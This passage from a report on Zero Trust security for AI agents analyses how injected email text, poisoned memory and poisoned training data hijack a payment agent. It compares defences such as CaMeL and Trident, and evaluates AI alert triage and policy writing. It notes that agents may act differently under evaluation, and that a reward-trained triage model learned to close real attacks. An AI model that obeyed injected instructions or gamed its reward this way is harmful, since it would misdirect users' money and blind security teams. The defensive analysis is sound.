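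The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also ask that agents prove they are running "expected and unmodified code". Kasselman and colleagues allow such evidence, including measurements of the software and proofs from secure hardware, as a condition for issuing or renewing a credential, but they don't require any particular method. This evidence would expose the replaced program. It might not cover the language model, which in their design is separate from the agent and often runs on another company's servers. The model's provider could replace it without any change to the payment agent's code.

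Unchanged code is also weaker evidence for an agent than for ordinary software. A conventional payment program follows the rules in its code, but the payment agent's behaviour also depends on the emails it reads, so it can pay the right supplier once and the wrong one later with the same code and model. AEGIS addresses this by attesting to behaviour. Its signed records are evidence that the monitored actions stayed within the profile, provided that the monitoring software reports accurately. They don't establish that the profile was right, or that the agent was still pursuing its user's purpose. If a supplier's email persuaded the payment agent to pay a fraudulent invoice for $4,900, and the company's records already contained the fraudster's account, the identity, token, code and recorded behaviour could all pass their checks.

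## Untrusted text, data and models that access control misses

The payment agent opens an email from Northfield Paper with an invoice for $3,200 and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The invoice is genuine, but a thief who had broken into the supplier's mailbox added the false note before the email went out.

If the agent tried to pay the new account directly, the decision point would refuse the payment, because the account has to match the company's records. But suppliers do change banks, so suppose the company lets the agent update the supplier register. The agent enters the new account number in the register and then pays the invoice.

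| Check | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Identity | The registered agent is running on its registered server |
| Delegation | Ana started the task, and she may edit the register and pay invoices |
| Reading the email | The message is in the suppliers' mailbox and came from Northfield's real address |
| Editing the register | Ana's grant covers it |
| Payment | The supplier, account and amount match the records, and the payment is within both limits |

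Every check gives a correct result, but the thief still gets the money because the last check compares the account with a record that the agent had just changed based on what the thief told it.

Li and colleagues contrast hijacked agents like this one with two easier cases. Authentication stops a rogue agent that has no valid credentials, and authorisation limits a hostile agent that has them, but neither helps against a hijacked agent.

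Zero Trust establishes that a request is authentic and allowed, but not that it serves the user's purpose. Rules can narrow this gap, but somebody has to think of each one in advance. In this case, a rule that only a person may edit the register would have prevented the theft.

An attacker can misdirect an agent without giving it an order. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that an agent can carry out exactly the steps its user intended and still send money to an account number that an attacker supplied. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) adds a subtler case, in which text influences a judgement, such as a product ranking, without posing as a command. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) makes the general point that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as content.

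Operating systems largely solved a similar problem by keeping programs in memory that nobody can overwrite and data in memory that the processor will not run. Language models still mix instructions with data, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats it as an open question whether anyone can build a practical model that provably separates them.

### Training data, model files and memory

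A gateway can inspect the email when it arrives during the task, but training data affects the model long before then. Suppose the company trains the agent's model further on ten years of its own invoices, each marked as paid or refused. Access control can keep outsiders from editing that archive, but it doesn't help if some of the "paid" invoices were frauds that nobody noticed. The fraudsters would have submitted them in the ordinary way, and the model would learn that such invoices are fine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list data poisoning, the corruption of training data, among the ways to degrade or bias an agent's decisions.

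The company can check a provenance record, which lists where each batch in the archive came from and who changed it. It can also compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. A matching hash therefore shows that the archive is the same as last month, including any frauds that were already in it. Staff can inspect samples, but they will probably miss a handful of bad records among hundreds of thousands, and they can't easily tell from a record how it will affect the trained model.

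The model file raises the same problem. A hash shows that the file arrived intact, and a digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this file. Neither shows how the model behaves. A developer who had unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data would sign it in good faith, and the signature would be valid. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the company never receives the file and so cannot hash it.

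Testing examines behaviour, but only on the inputs that testers try. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Passing a test is therefore better evidence of how a system behaves under test conditions than of how it behaves in normal use.

On suppliers, the same guidance recommends a registry of third-party components, a list of approved tools and versions, and a software bill of materials, which lists what a product contains. It also describes attackers who publish a malicious tool under a name similar to that of a legitimate one, and tools that load new packages while running. A bill of materials describes the product as shipped, so it may not cover code that a tool fetches later.

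The company can check who sent a retrieved document, which server delivered it and when it last changed. Northfield's email passes all of these checks because it did come from Northfield's mailbox, but provenance doesn't establish whether the email's claims are true.

Storing data in an agent's memory can even erase the record of where it came from. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember the details, and the invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed. The account number now comes from the agent's own notes, which a company might well treat as trusted.

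*After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) tests attacks of this kind, and models vary in how they respond. In one run, GPT-5.4 ignored a payment address in a free-text buyer question on a product page, left its memory unchanged and used the one from a structured field elsewhere. In another, GLM-5 saved a forged management note to its memory but did not act on it in five later rounds. Neither attack succeeded, but GLM-5 still had the false note in its memory and might have used it later.

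### Separating the plan from the reading

A different approach is to accept that some text will be hostile and limit what it can influence. The best-known version is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant between two language models. A privileged model makes the plan and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools.

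Separating the privileged model from the quarantined one protects the plan but not the values that pass through it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes this flaw, which Debenedetti and colleagues found. If a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes, the quarantined model has to extract the address. Hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model's plan, though sound, then sends the document there.

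CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from. For the payment agent it would work as follows.

1. The privileged model reads Ana's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't seen any email at this point.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables whose contents the privileged model never sees.
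3. Where the plan needs something from a text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a fixed format, such as an amount of money.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the tags. It can allow the call or deny it, and a system can also ask the user.

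A naive plan might look like this:

```
email   = get_email("Northfield Paper")
amount  = ask_quarantined("total due", email)
account = ask_quarantined("account to pay", email)
pay(account, amount)
```

The email is untrusted, so `account` is untrusted too, and a policy that payments may go only to trusted recipients stops the last line from running, whatever the thief wrote in the note. A better plan would take the account from the supplier register, as long as the agent has not been allowed to copy the thief's number into it.

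The policy has to treat the amount differently, because the amount on an invoice always comes from the supplier. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a stricter rule that lets an agent send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. Under that rule, the payment agent could never pay an invoice using the total printed on it.

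Zero Trust terms partly describe CaMeL. Its interpreter is a policy enforcement point, and its policies serve as the policy decision point. But SP 800-207 assigns trust to subjects, devices and requests. It has no term for the origin of an account number inside a request, and CaMeL's decision depends on that origin.

### What the separation costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work, with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL originally completed 67% of tasks. Two attacks succeeded in the original evaluation, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). In one, the user had told the agent to follow a document's payment instructions. In the other, the agent only quoted some hotel reviews, which happened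 to meet the benchmark's test for a successful attack.

Later reruns of CaMeL found lower completion rates. Garby and colleagues and Nikolaou and colleagues ran it, and *Trident* (2026), *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) each ran it for comparison with their own systems.

| Rerun of CaMeL with its policies on | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | Not tested |
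| *Trident*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| *Trident*, GPT-4.1 | 42.3% | 0.0% |
| *Kairos* | 40.4% | 0.4% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks only, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| *SecureClaw* | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |

Without any defence, GPT-4.1 completed 82.5% of the tasks in the *Trident* tests and Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.6%, so CaMeL roughly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. Most of these figures come from teams with a competing design, who had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, but the highest figure in the table comes from a team that was extending it.

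The policies account for much of the loss. In Garby and colleagues' runs with GPT-5.2, completion fell from 66.7% to 37.5% when they switched the policies on. Plans that don't work account for another part. Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 tasks without any attack, under both CaMeL and their own extension of it. Both systems blocked 17 of the tasks, and in another 22 the plan ran under both but failed to do what the user had asked. Better models should reduce the number of failed plans, but not necessarily the number of blocked tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that in many of CaMeL's successful defences the user's task also went unfinished, sometimes because the model had not written a program that the interpreter could parse.

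The low attack rates also partly reflect the benchmark. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the banking set's 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, such as transferring money when the user wants a summary of recent transactions. Fixing the plan in advance defeats those attacks without tracking sources, so only the other 47 combinations test the tags and policies. The benchmark is also somewhat too easy for strong models. In the *Trident* tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack with no defence.

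Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, think CaMeL fails at some tasks because it treats all untrusted input as equally risky. They would allow read-only actions after a basic check, ask for a quick confirmation before changes to the user's own files, and reserve the full checks for actions such as payments. This would help with many office tasks, but not with the payment agent, whose main job would still need the full checks.

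Agents probably have to lose some capability to resist prompt injection. In June 2025, eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere proposed several designs for resisting these attacks, and said the designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, calls their paper an excellent addition to the literature.

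### When the document decides what to do

CaMeL has particular trouble with a request like "take care of what the caterer's email asks for", because nobody can write the plan before reading the email. *Trident*, published in November 2026, is an attempt to handle such requests. In its main example, which resembles the theft from the payment agent, a manager forwards a caterer's invoice in which somebody has inserted a line saying the bank details have changed.

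Trident uses three language models. Before any of them reads the email, the first writes the rules for the task, based only on the user's request and the company's standing policy. Here the rules permit one payment of at most $5,000, to an account from the company's vendor records. The second model reads the email and answers fixed questions about it, such as whether it contains an invoice and which of the three vendors on file sent it. The third plans the next step from those answers and never sees the email. Ordinary software checks every call. It accepts the amount from the invoice, up to the cap, but takes the recipient's account only from the vendor record.

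The false account is therefore useless to the thief. Trident would also stop the version in which the agent edits the register first, because a record that an agent has changed on the basis of untrusted text counts as untrusted. It would still allow an inflated payment below the cap and, if the company declares the register trustworthy, a payment to a false account that a clerk had typed into it by hand.

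Trident measures how much the email can influence the planner. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among three vendors about 1.58 bits, and an administrator sets a limit on the total. If the limits add up to *n* bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2ⁿ courses of action, all else being equal. The proof is sound, but the bound is loose in practice. The median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback on whether calls had succeeded. Even the low end of those ranges, 24 bits in total, would allow about 17 million courses of action. The limits were set too high to matter in the main tests, so the protection there came from the rules, the user's review and hiding the text.

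The test set for these experiments, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them part of the plan depends on what the agent reads. With GPT-4.1, an undefended agent carried out the attacker's action in 68.1% of attacked runs. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but only 9.8% of the attacked tasks were completed. Trident completed 54.2%, and 4.1% of attacks succeeded if the user approved every request. None succeeded if the user rejected each request that showed the attacker's action.

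FIDES, an earlier system that labels data in a similar way, completed more attacked tasks than Trident with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could request approval (75.2% against 64.4%), although it made more requests. In the 18 tasks where the choice of actions depends on the document, Trident completed 22% to 41% of attacked runs across models. A run cost 10 to 24 cents, so processing the payment agent's 200 invoices might cost $20 to $48 a day.

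Other successors from 2026 address narrower problems:

- **Memory.** Girrens and Wang store each result with its tags, so Monday's account number is still untrusted on Tuesday. Attack success fell to 0.0% on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version with several requests in a row. But enforcing the tags cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% on the first and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the second.
- **Several agents.** Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and still hijacked it. One agent fetched a hostile database entry, and a second copied it into a request to the third, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction. They added a separate channel for untrusted data. Attack success on their benchmark was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with the new channel.
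- **Sequences of actions.** Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it starts. A company could use this to forbid any plan that changes a supplier's account and then pays it without an approval in between. Their system caught all seven unsafe plans that they wrote for a security operations centre, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. They chose the seven rules because CaMeL cannot easily express them, so the comparison mainly confirms that the extension works.

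The result from Peters-Gill and colleagues matters for delegation. A token whose permissions narrow at every step limits what the third agent may do, but the agent must also be able to distinguish the parts of a request that came from Ana from those that came from a database.

The system built by Garby and colleagues may show the limit of tracking sources. Its planner can declare an untrusted value acceptable when the user's request calls for it, but only before the planner has read anything. With GPT-5.2, the system completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Both involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking sources can prevent this only by blocking every such payment, because the user has chosen to trust the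 file. *Trident* has the same limit, since it does not check whether content is true.

### Filters

Most organisations will start with a simpler defence, a filter that scans incoming text for hidden instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such filters along with other input checks, but claim only that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. Willison is more critical, arguing that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security because attackers look for the remaining 1%. If a filter had an independent 99% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

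Training a model to ignore injected instructions has a similar weakness. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, completed about 80% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack and let 1.9% of the attacks succeed. On the more varied tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026), it completed 53.4%, and the attack success rate was more than four times as high.

Unlike CaMeL, a filter has to recognise hostile text to stop it. A CaMeL rule that the recipient's account must come from the register works the same way whether or not anyone recognises the text as hostile. Filters are still worth having, since they leave most of the agent's abilities intact and can reduce how often hostile text reaches the other defences. But a filter has little basis for flagging the thief's note about a change of banks, which contains no strange commands and looks like the notes that honest suppliers send.

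### Are human insiders any different?

One might object that none of this is new. Accounts clerks with valid logins and full permission to pay also fall for fraudulent requests to change bank details, and Zero Trust doesn't verify a clerk's purpose either. If companies accept that risk, it seems unfair to count the same weakness against Zero Trust for AI.

The objection is right about the limit, but much of what companies do to guard against mistakes and fraud by clerks also applies to agents. A careful company doesn't let the person who changes a supplier's bank details also pay that supplier, and it calls the supplier on a number already on file before the change takes effect. Either precaution would have saved the $3,200. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a compromised agent as an insider threat and recommend similar measures. They would separate the agents that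 read from those that act, keep agents from writing to the logs, and require several agents to approve moderately risky actions, with a person's approval as well for very risky ones.

Approval by several agents is a weaker check than approval by several people, though, if the agents are copies of one model. Two copies that read the same email will probably make the same mistake, while two clerks with different experience may notice different things. The second approval adds much more if it comes from a different model, or from a program that receives only the register and the proposed payment.

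Agents also can't be deterred by the threat of dismissal or prosecution, as clerks can, and the thief who hijacks an agent may be in another country. Agents are harder to vet too. An employer can look at a clerk's years of work, but the model behind an agent may be a few weeks old, and its provider may soon replace it. Different clerks may not fall for the same trick, but one that fools a model may work at every company that uses the model.

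A company can also wipe an agent's memory every evening and keep the part that decides on payments from ever reading the mail, neither of which it can do with a clerk.

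## Using AI to judge access requests and detect misuse

When the payment agent changed Northfield Paper's bank account and then paid into it, each request passed on its own, but together they should have looked suspicious. A policy decision point with a record of the first request could have flagged the second. SP 800-207 leaves this kind of judgement to the trust algorithm, so that is the obvious place to use AI in access decisions.

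### How the trust algorithm decides

When the HR employee opened the staff database, the algorithm used four inputs: the request and the company's information on the employee, the laptop and the database's requirements. Rose and colleagues add a fifth, threat intelligence, which usually comes from an outside service and includes reports of new malware.

A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions for each resource and grants access only if the request meets all of them. A score-based algorithm weights each source of information, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold for that resource. If the total is too low, the algorithm can deny the request or grant less access, for example by letting an employee read a file but not edit it.

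SP 800-207 gives no formula, so suppose a company uses these weights for its staff database, with a threshold of 0.80.

| Evidence | Weight | Employee whose laptop lacks a patch | Intruder using a healthy laptop and a stolen login |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Device | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Behaviour | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Threat reports | 0.15 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted score | | 0.85 | 0.85 |

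Scoring admits both the employee and the intruder. It is sensible to admit the employee despite a late patch, but the intruder gets in because a valid login and a healthy laptop outweigh extremely suspicious behaviour. A criteria-based algorithm that requires a patched laptop would refuse the employee and admit the intruder, unless it also had a condition on behaviour. A company can combine the two methods by checking a few strict conditions first and scoring only the requests that pass.

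Algorithms also differ in whether they use the subject's history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request alone, which is faster but can miss an attacker who stays within the role of the stolen account. A contextual algorithm also uses the subject's recent activity. Rose and colleagues give the example of an HR employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. If the requests suddenly pass 100 a day, a contextual algorithm can raise an alert, even though the employee is allowed to open each record.

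They think a trust algorithm should ideally be contextual, but warn that repeated login prompts for ordinary behaviour will annoy people. They also expect the system to wrongly refuse some requests while administrators tune the criteria or weights.

The HR example doesn't need AI, since a counter with a limit of 100 would be enough. AI becomes attractive when thousands of people and programs each have their own normal pattern and nobody has time to set a limit for each.

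### Where AI can enter

Scoring behaviour is only one of the jobs that an organisation might give to AI.

| Task | What the AI produces | What a mistake can cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring behaviour | A number for the trust algorithm | A refused employee or an admitted intruder |
| Finding excess permissions | A list of permissions to withdraw | Somebody loses access they need once a year |
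| Drafting policy | Access rules in code | A permission that nobody intended |
| Proposing network segments | Groups of machines to put behind one gateway | A broken application, or an open path for an intruder |
| Triaging alerts | A choice of which alerts analysts see | An attack that nobody investigates |
| Containing an intrusion | A suspended account or an isolated machine | An outage that the company inflicts on itself |

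A person can check withdrawn permissions, new policies and network segments before they take effect. The company can also test a proposed segment against last month's recorded traffic to see which connections it would have cut, although a month of traffic won't include the annual audit. Behaviour scores, triage and containment affect live requests, so mistakes take effect before anyone reviews them.

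Some of this work is also simple. A program can find unused permissions by subtracting the permissions that appear in the access log from the permissions granted. Deciding whether someone still needs a permission they haven't used is harder, and a language model might help with that.

### The case for speed

CISA's 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), describes attack tools such as ARTEX and Cairn, in which AI agents automate stages of an intrusion. CISA has responded to "numerous incidents" involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026).

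According to the alert, attackers using these tools rely on the same tactics and target the same vulnerabilities, but they work faster and at greater scale, so they reach more organisations and try more routes into each. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued similar alerts.

Zorz (2026) writes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that an intrusion can go from a first foothold to data theft in minutes, too fast for a response that relies only on people. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to shut down a production system still takes an hour.

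This is a good argument for automatic responses, but a weaker one for AI. CISA recommends least privilege, segmented networks and monitoring for high-volume bursts of activity, which a simple counter can detect. It also recommends designating people who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". It doesn't tell organisations to buy AI defences. Approving an action in advance removes most of Roth's hour, whether a person, a fixed rule or a model then triggers it. AI would help most with intrusions that are fast but don't exceed any simple limit.

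### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large company handles 10 million access requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. Each day it raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

In general, if a fraction *p* of requests is malicious, the detector catches a fraction *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, then

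share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Because *p* is so small here, the result depends almost entirely on *f*. Perfect detection would add only one true alarm and leave the share at about 1%. Reducing the false-alarm rate would raise the share much more.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |
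| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 50% |

For half the alarms to be real, the detector can raise only 99 false ones, a rate of about 0.00099%, or one in 101,000 legitimate requests. That is about a hundredth of the false-alarm rate of a detector that already sounds excellent.

The right response to an alarm therefore depends on the consequences of a false one. Reviewing the 10,099 daily alarms for ten minutes each would take about 210 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Blocking every flagged request would stop 10,000 legitimate requests a day.

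Step-up authentication, in which the system asks for further proof of identity before it proceeds, takes much less time. If a prompt on a registered phone takes 15 seconds, 10,000 unnecessary prompts a day would take up about 42 hours across the company. The answers also provide new evidence. If 95% of legitimate users pass and 90% of attackers fail, analysts would have about 500 legitimate users and 89 attackers left to review. About 15% of these cases would be real attacks, and 12 analysts could handle them all.

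But ten attackers would still get through, and step-up works poorly for the payment agent. An agent has no phone, so the prompt goes to Ana. She can confirm that she started the task, but she has no reason to doubt Northfield's email, so she would probably approve the payment to the thief. A second proof of identity helps when someone has stolen an identity, but it doesn't help if the right person or program is acting on false information.

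The calculation also treats each request separately, which makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. An intruder usually makes many requests, and a detector that misses the first may catch a later one. Several weak signs about one account can justify an alarm that none of them would justify alone.

### Behaviour scores in tests

Published studies can report false-alarm rates far above 0.1%. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that scores behaviour on Amazon's cloud service, and reports a mean detection rate of 91.8%, against 33.2% for a rule-based system. The scoring system's false-alarm rate was 4.1% to 6.7%, compared with 18.4% for the rules. If the lower rate applied to each of the 10 million requests, the company would get about 410,000 false alarms a day for 92 true ones.

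In the same study, the average time to detect a stolen credential fell from 72 hours to under 0.8 minutes. The 72 hours included time people spent sorting alerts by hand, so the drop reflects automation as well as the quality of the scores.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, accounts for the low base rate of attacks by measuring how many a method finds while raising no more than ten false alarms a day. Canale simulated a company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 200 people, 35 sources of logs, about 415,000 events a day and 26 types of attack. The simulation also included harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as night-time backups and emergency repairs.

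| Method | Attacks found at its normal setting | False alarms a day at that setting | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patterns of known attacks | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Behaviour compared with each subject's own past | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Fixed rules with exceptions tuned to the company | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Tuned rules and behaviour, combined | 63% | 11 | 63% |
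| The same, with links between accounts, devices and services | 71% | 19 | 71% |

Behaviour scoring did badly alone and tuned rules did fairly well, but combining them gave the best results. To combine them, the system gives each account or device a risk *r* between 0 and 1, which a new signal of weight *w* changes to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). From a starting risk of 0, two signals of weight 0.4 and 0.5 give a risk of 0.7, enough for an alert. Signals that fire often get less weight, so one that appears 90 times a day counts for a tenth of its original weight. Risk halves every six hours if there are no new signals.

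In SP 800-207's terms, this is a contextual, score-based calculation, and it uses no language model. More sophisticated machine learning didn't necessarily help. When Canale added a neural network that had learned which connections were normal, the share of attacks found within the limit fell from 52% to 33%.

The links matter most for attacks that move between systems. If a stolen laptop session leads to a production account and then to a database, each system's logs contain only one weak sign. Passing some of the risk from each account or device to its neighbours raised detection of such attacks from 62% to 81%, with the same limit on false alarms.

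Two other results are less encouraging. When the simulated company and its traffic grew tenfold, the share of attacks that one of the combined methods found within the limit fell from 62% to 32%, because each attack had to stand out from ten times as much ordinary activity. On ten attack types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules, detection fell from 97% to 30% for the linked method and from 85% to 22% for the rules alone. Both approaches lost more than two thirds of their detection on these new attacks, although AI vendors often promise to catch new attacks that rules miss.

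Detection is also easier in the simulation than in practice, as Canale acknowledges, because every system keeps complete logs and all the records that connect them are present. On a set of real login records, the methods found the attackers' activity within the limit only once.

### Language models that sort alerts

Canale also tested language models as a filter between the detector and the analysts. Google's Gemini 4 and a smaller Gemini model read each alert with the related events and could close it as harmless. They cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about 3. But of the 39 attacks the detector had found, analysts would not have seen 12 with Gemini 4 or 17 with the smaller model, because the model closed every alert for them.

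Missing 31% to 44% of attacks is too many for a filter that works alone. The number of missed attacks is a better measure than the number of closed alerts, which would make this result look like a success.

The results improved when fixed rules limited which alerts the model could close. In Canale's complete system, any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more goes directly to an analyst. Gemini 4 reads most of the rest, but may close an alert only if it reports at least 0.9 confidence that the activity is harmless. Over three simulated periods, the detector found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The model dismissed none of the other 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods it dismissed 4 of 23, so the first result was partly luck.

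Training a small model to triage security alerts made it worse at recognising unfamiliar attacks. After ordinary training on labelled examples, it wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it had not seen. Canale then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and the error rate on these alerts rose to between 43% and 86% in six runs.

The reward may explain this. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an attack to an analyst earned 0.5, and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it on earns 0.5*p*, so closing earns more whenever *p* is below 0.4. A security team would rarely want to ignore an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. Canale offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, and a much heavier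 penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

### Policies written by language models

Most organisations write their access rules in ordinary prose, and somebody has to turn them into code. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), both at Apple, tested two ways of using the same Claude model to do this on 372 statements from an existing dataset.

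One method gave the model a statement and asked for the code in a single prompt. In the other, longer process, the model first identified who may do what to which resource and under which conditions. Ordinary software compared the answer with a list of the organisation's valid terms. The model then wrote the code, and further software checked it, returned errors for correction and ran tests. The single prompt produced correct policies for 15.3% of the statements, and the longer process for 50.3%.

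Most of the difference comes from statements for which the single prompt produced no code. On the 77 statements where both methods produced code, 74.0% of the single-prompt policies passed every check, compared with 90.9% for the longer process. The longer process also rejected 166 of the 372 statements as too unclear. This is safer than guessing, but it leaves a person to write those policies.

Some errors in the single-prompt policies are dangerous because the code still runs normally. The model dropped conditions such as "their own records", so a rule meant for one patient's file could allow access to every patient's, and it could change "the assigned nurse" to any nurse. Five of the eight policies that should have prohibited something contained no working prohibition. The longer process got seven of those eight right and kept every condition on ownership or status, although only 14 policies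 had such a condition.

A policy counted as correct if it passed automatic tests, which the system derived from the model's own reading of the statement. If the model misread the statement, the policy and its tests could contain the same mistake. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that passing doesn't prove the policy matches the original intent, and suggest having a separate model or a person write the tests.

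*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a more independent check. The system translates each finished rule back into English, and a separate language model call judges whether the original text states that rule. If the check raises a doubt, a person receives the rule and the original sentence. Comparing two sentences is much easier than finding a missing condition in code.

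Models have more trouble inferring a compact set of rules from existing permissions. In *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025), one Gemini model's accuracy fell from 0.96 on a table of 500 entries to 0.64 on a table of 4,000. Even the 0.96 overstates the model's ability, because most entries in such a table are refusals, so a policy that refused everybody would also score well. Newer models would probably do better, but a large company's table has far more than 4,000 entries.

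Explaining rules in plain language appears easier. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) reports 96% to 99.8% accuracy for descriptions of policies with 8 to 22 rules. Another language model graded the descriptions, so these figures are less certain than they look. The system also merged two overlapping rules in a policy that had only three.

### A decision point made of agents

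*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, October 2026) goes much further and has language models make the access decision itself. Most of its nine agents correspond to an information source in SP 800-207. It is a different system from the similarly named Agent-ZTA, which limits what agents may do.

| Agents | Role |
| --- | --- |
| Policy engine | Calls the other agents and issues the decision |
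| Identity, certificates, threat detection | Each can refuse a request outright |
| Data access policy, device health, security events, compliance, activity logs | Contribute to a score if none of the previous three refuses |

All of them run on one copy of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, with different instructions. Their policy knowledge base is a set of searchable stores of written rules. When a request arrives, each agent searches its own store, adds up to five of the closest matches to its instructions, and returns a recommendation, a trust score, its confidence and its reasons. Ordinary software then averages the trust scores, weighted by confidence:

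*T* = Σ*cᵢsᵢ* / Σ*cᵢ*

where *sᵢ* is an agent's trust score and *cᵢ* its confidence. The request succeeds if *T* reaches the threshold for that part of the network. The policy engine repeats the evaluation every ten minutes while a session is open.

The tests use a simulated military network that two nations share. In one test, a drone requests write access to a classified data store. Four agents each give it a trust score of 1.0, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95, so *T* is 1.0 and passes the threshold of 0.85. In another, a drone presents a copied certificate already in use elsewhere. The certificate agent accepts it because the signature is valid, but the identity agent detects the second session and rejects it. The policy engine then revokes the certificate and isolates the sessions.

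For the main evaluation, Roy and colleagues generated 160 requests. Half had valid certificates, the right clearance and healthy devices. The other half had problems such as failed login checks, several sessions at once, unknown firmware or missing patches. They also wrote the same policies as if-then rules.

| | Agentic-ZTA | Fixed rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions | 95% | 100% |
| Bad requests allowed | 3 | 0 |
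| Good requests refused | 5 | 0 |
| Time for one decision | 46 to 134 seconds | 0.7 milliseconds |

The detailed results contain 78 bad requests and 82 good ones, although the dataset description gives 80 of each. The discrepancy is small and leaves the accuracy at 95%, but it should be corrected.

More fundamentally, the test could hardly have favoured the agents. The bad requests failed conditions that the written rules already covered, so fixed rules were almost bound to get everything right. Roy and colleagues argue that agents are still worthwhile because they can assess new threats, explain their decisions and adapt when somebody updates the policy store, but the study did not test new threats. The system did change its decision after a stored policy changed, but a fixed-rule system does the same when an administrator edits a rule, and somebody has to write the policy in either case.

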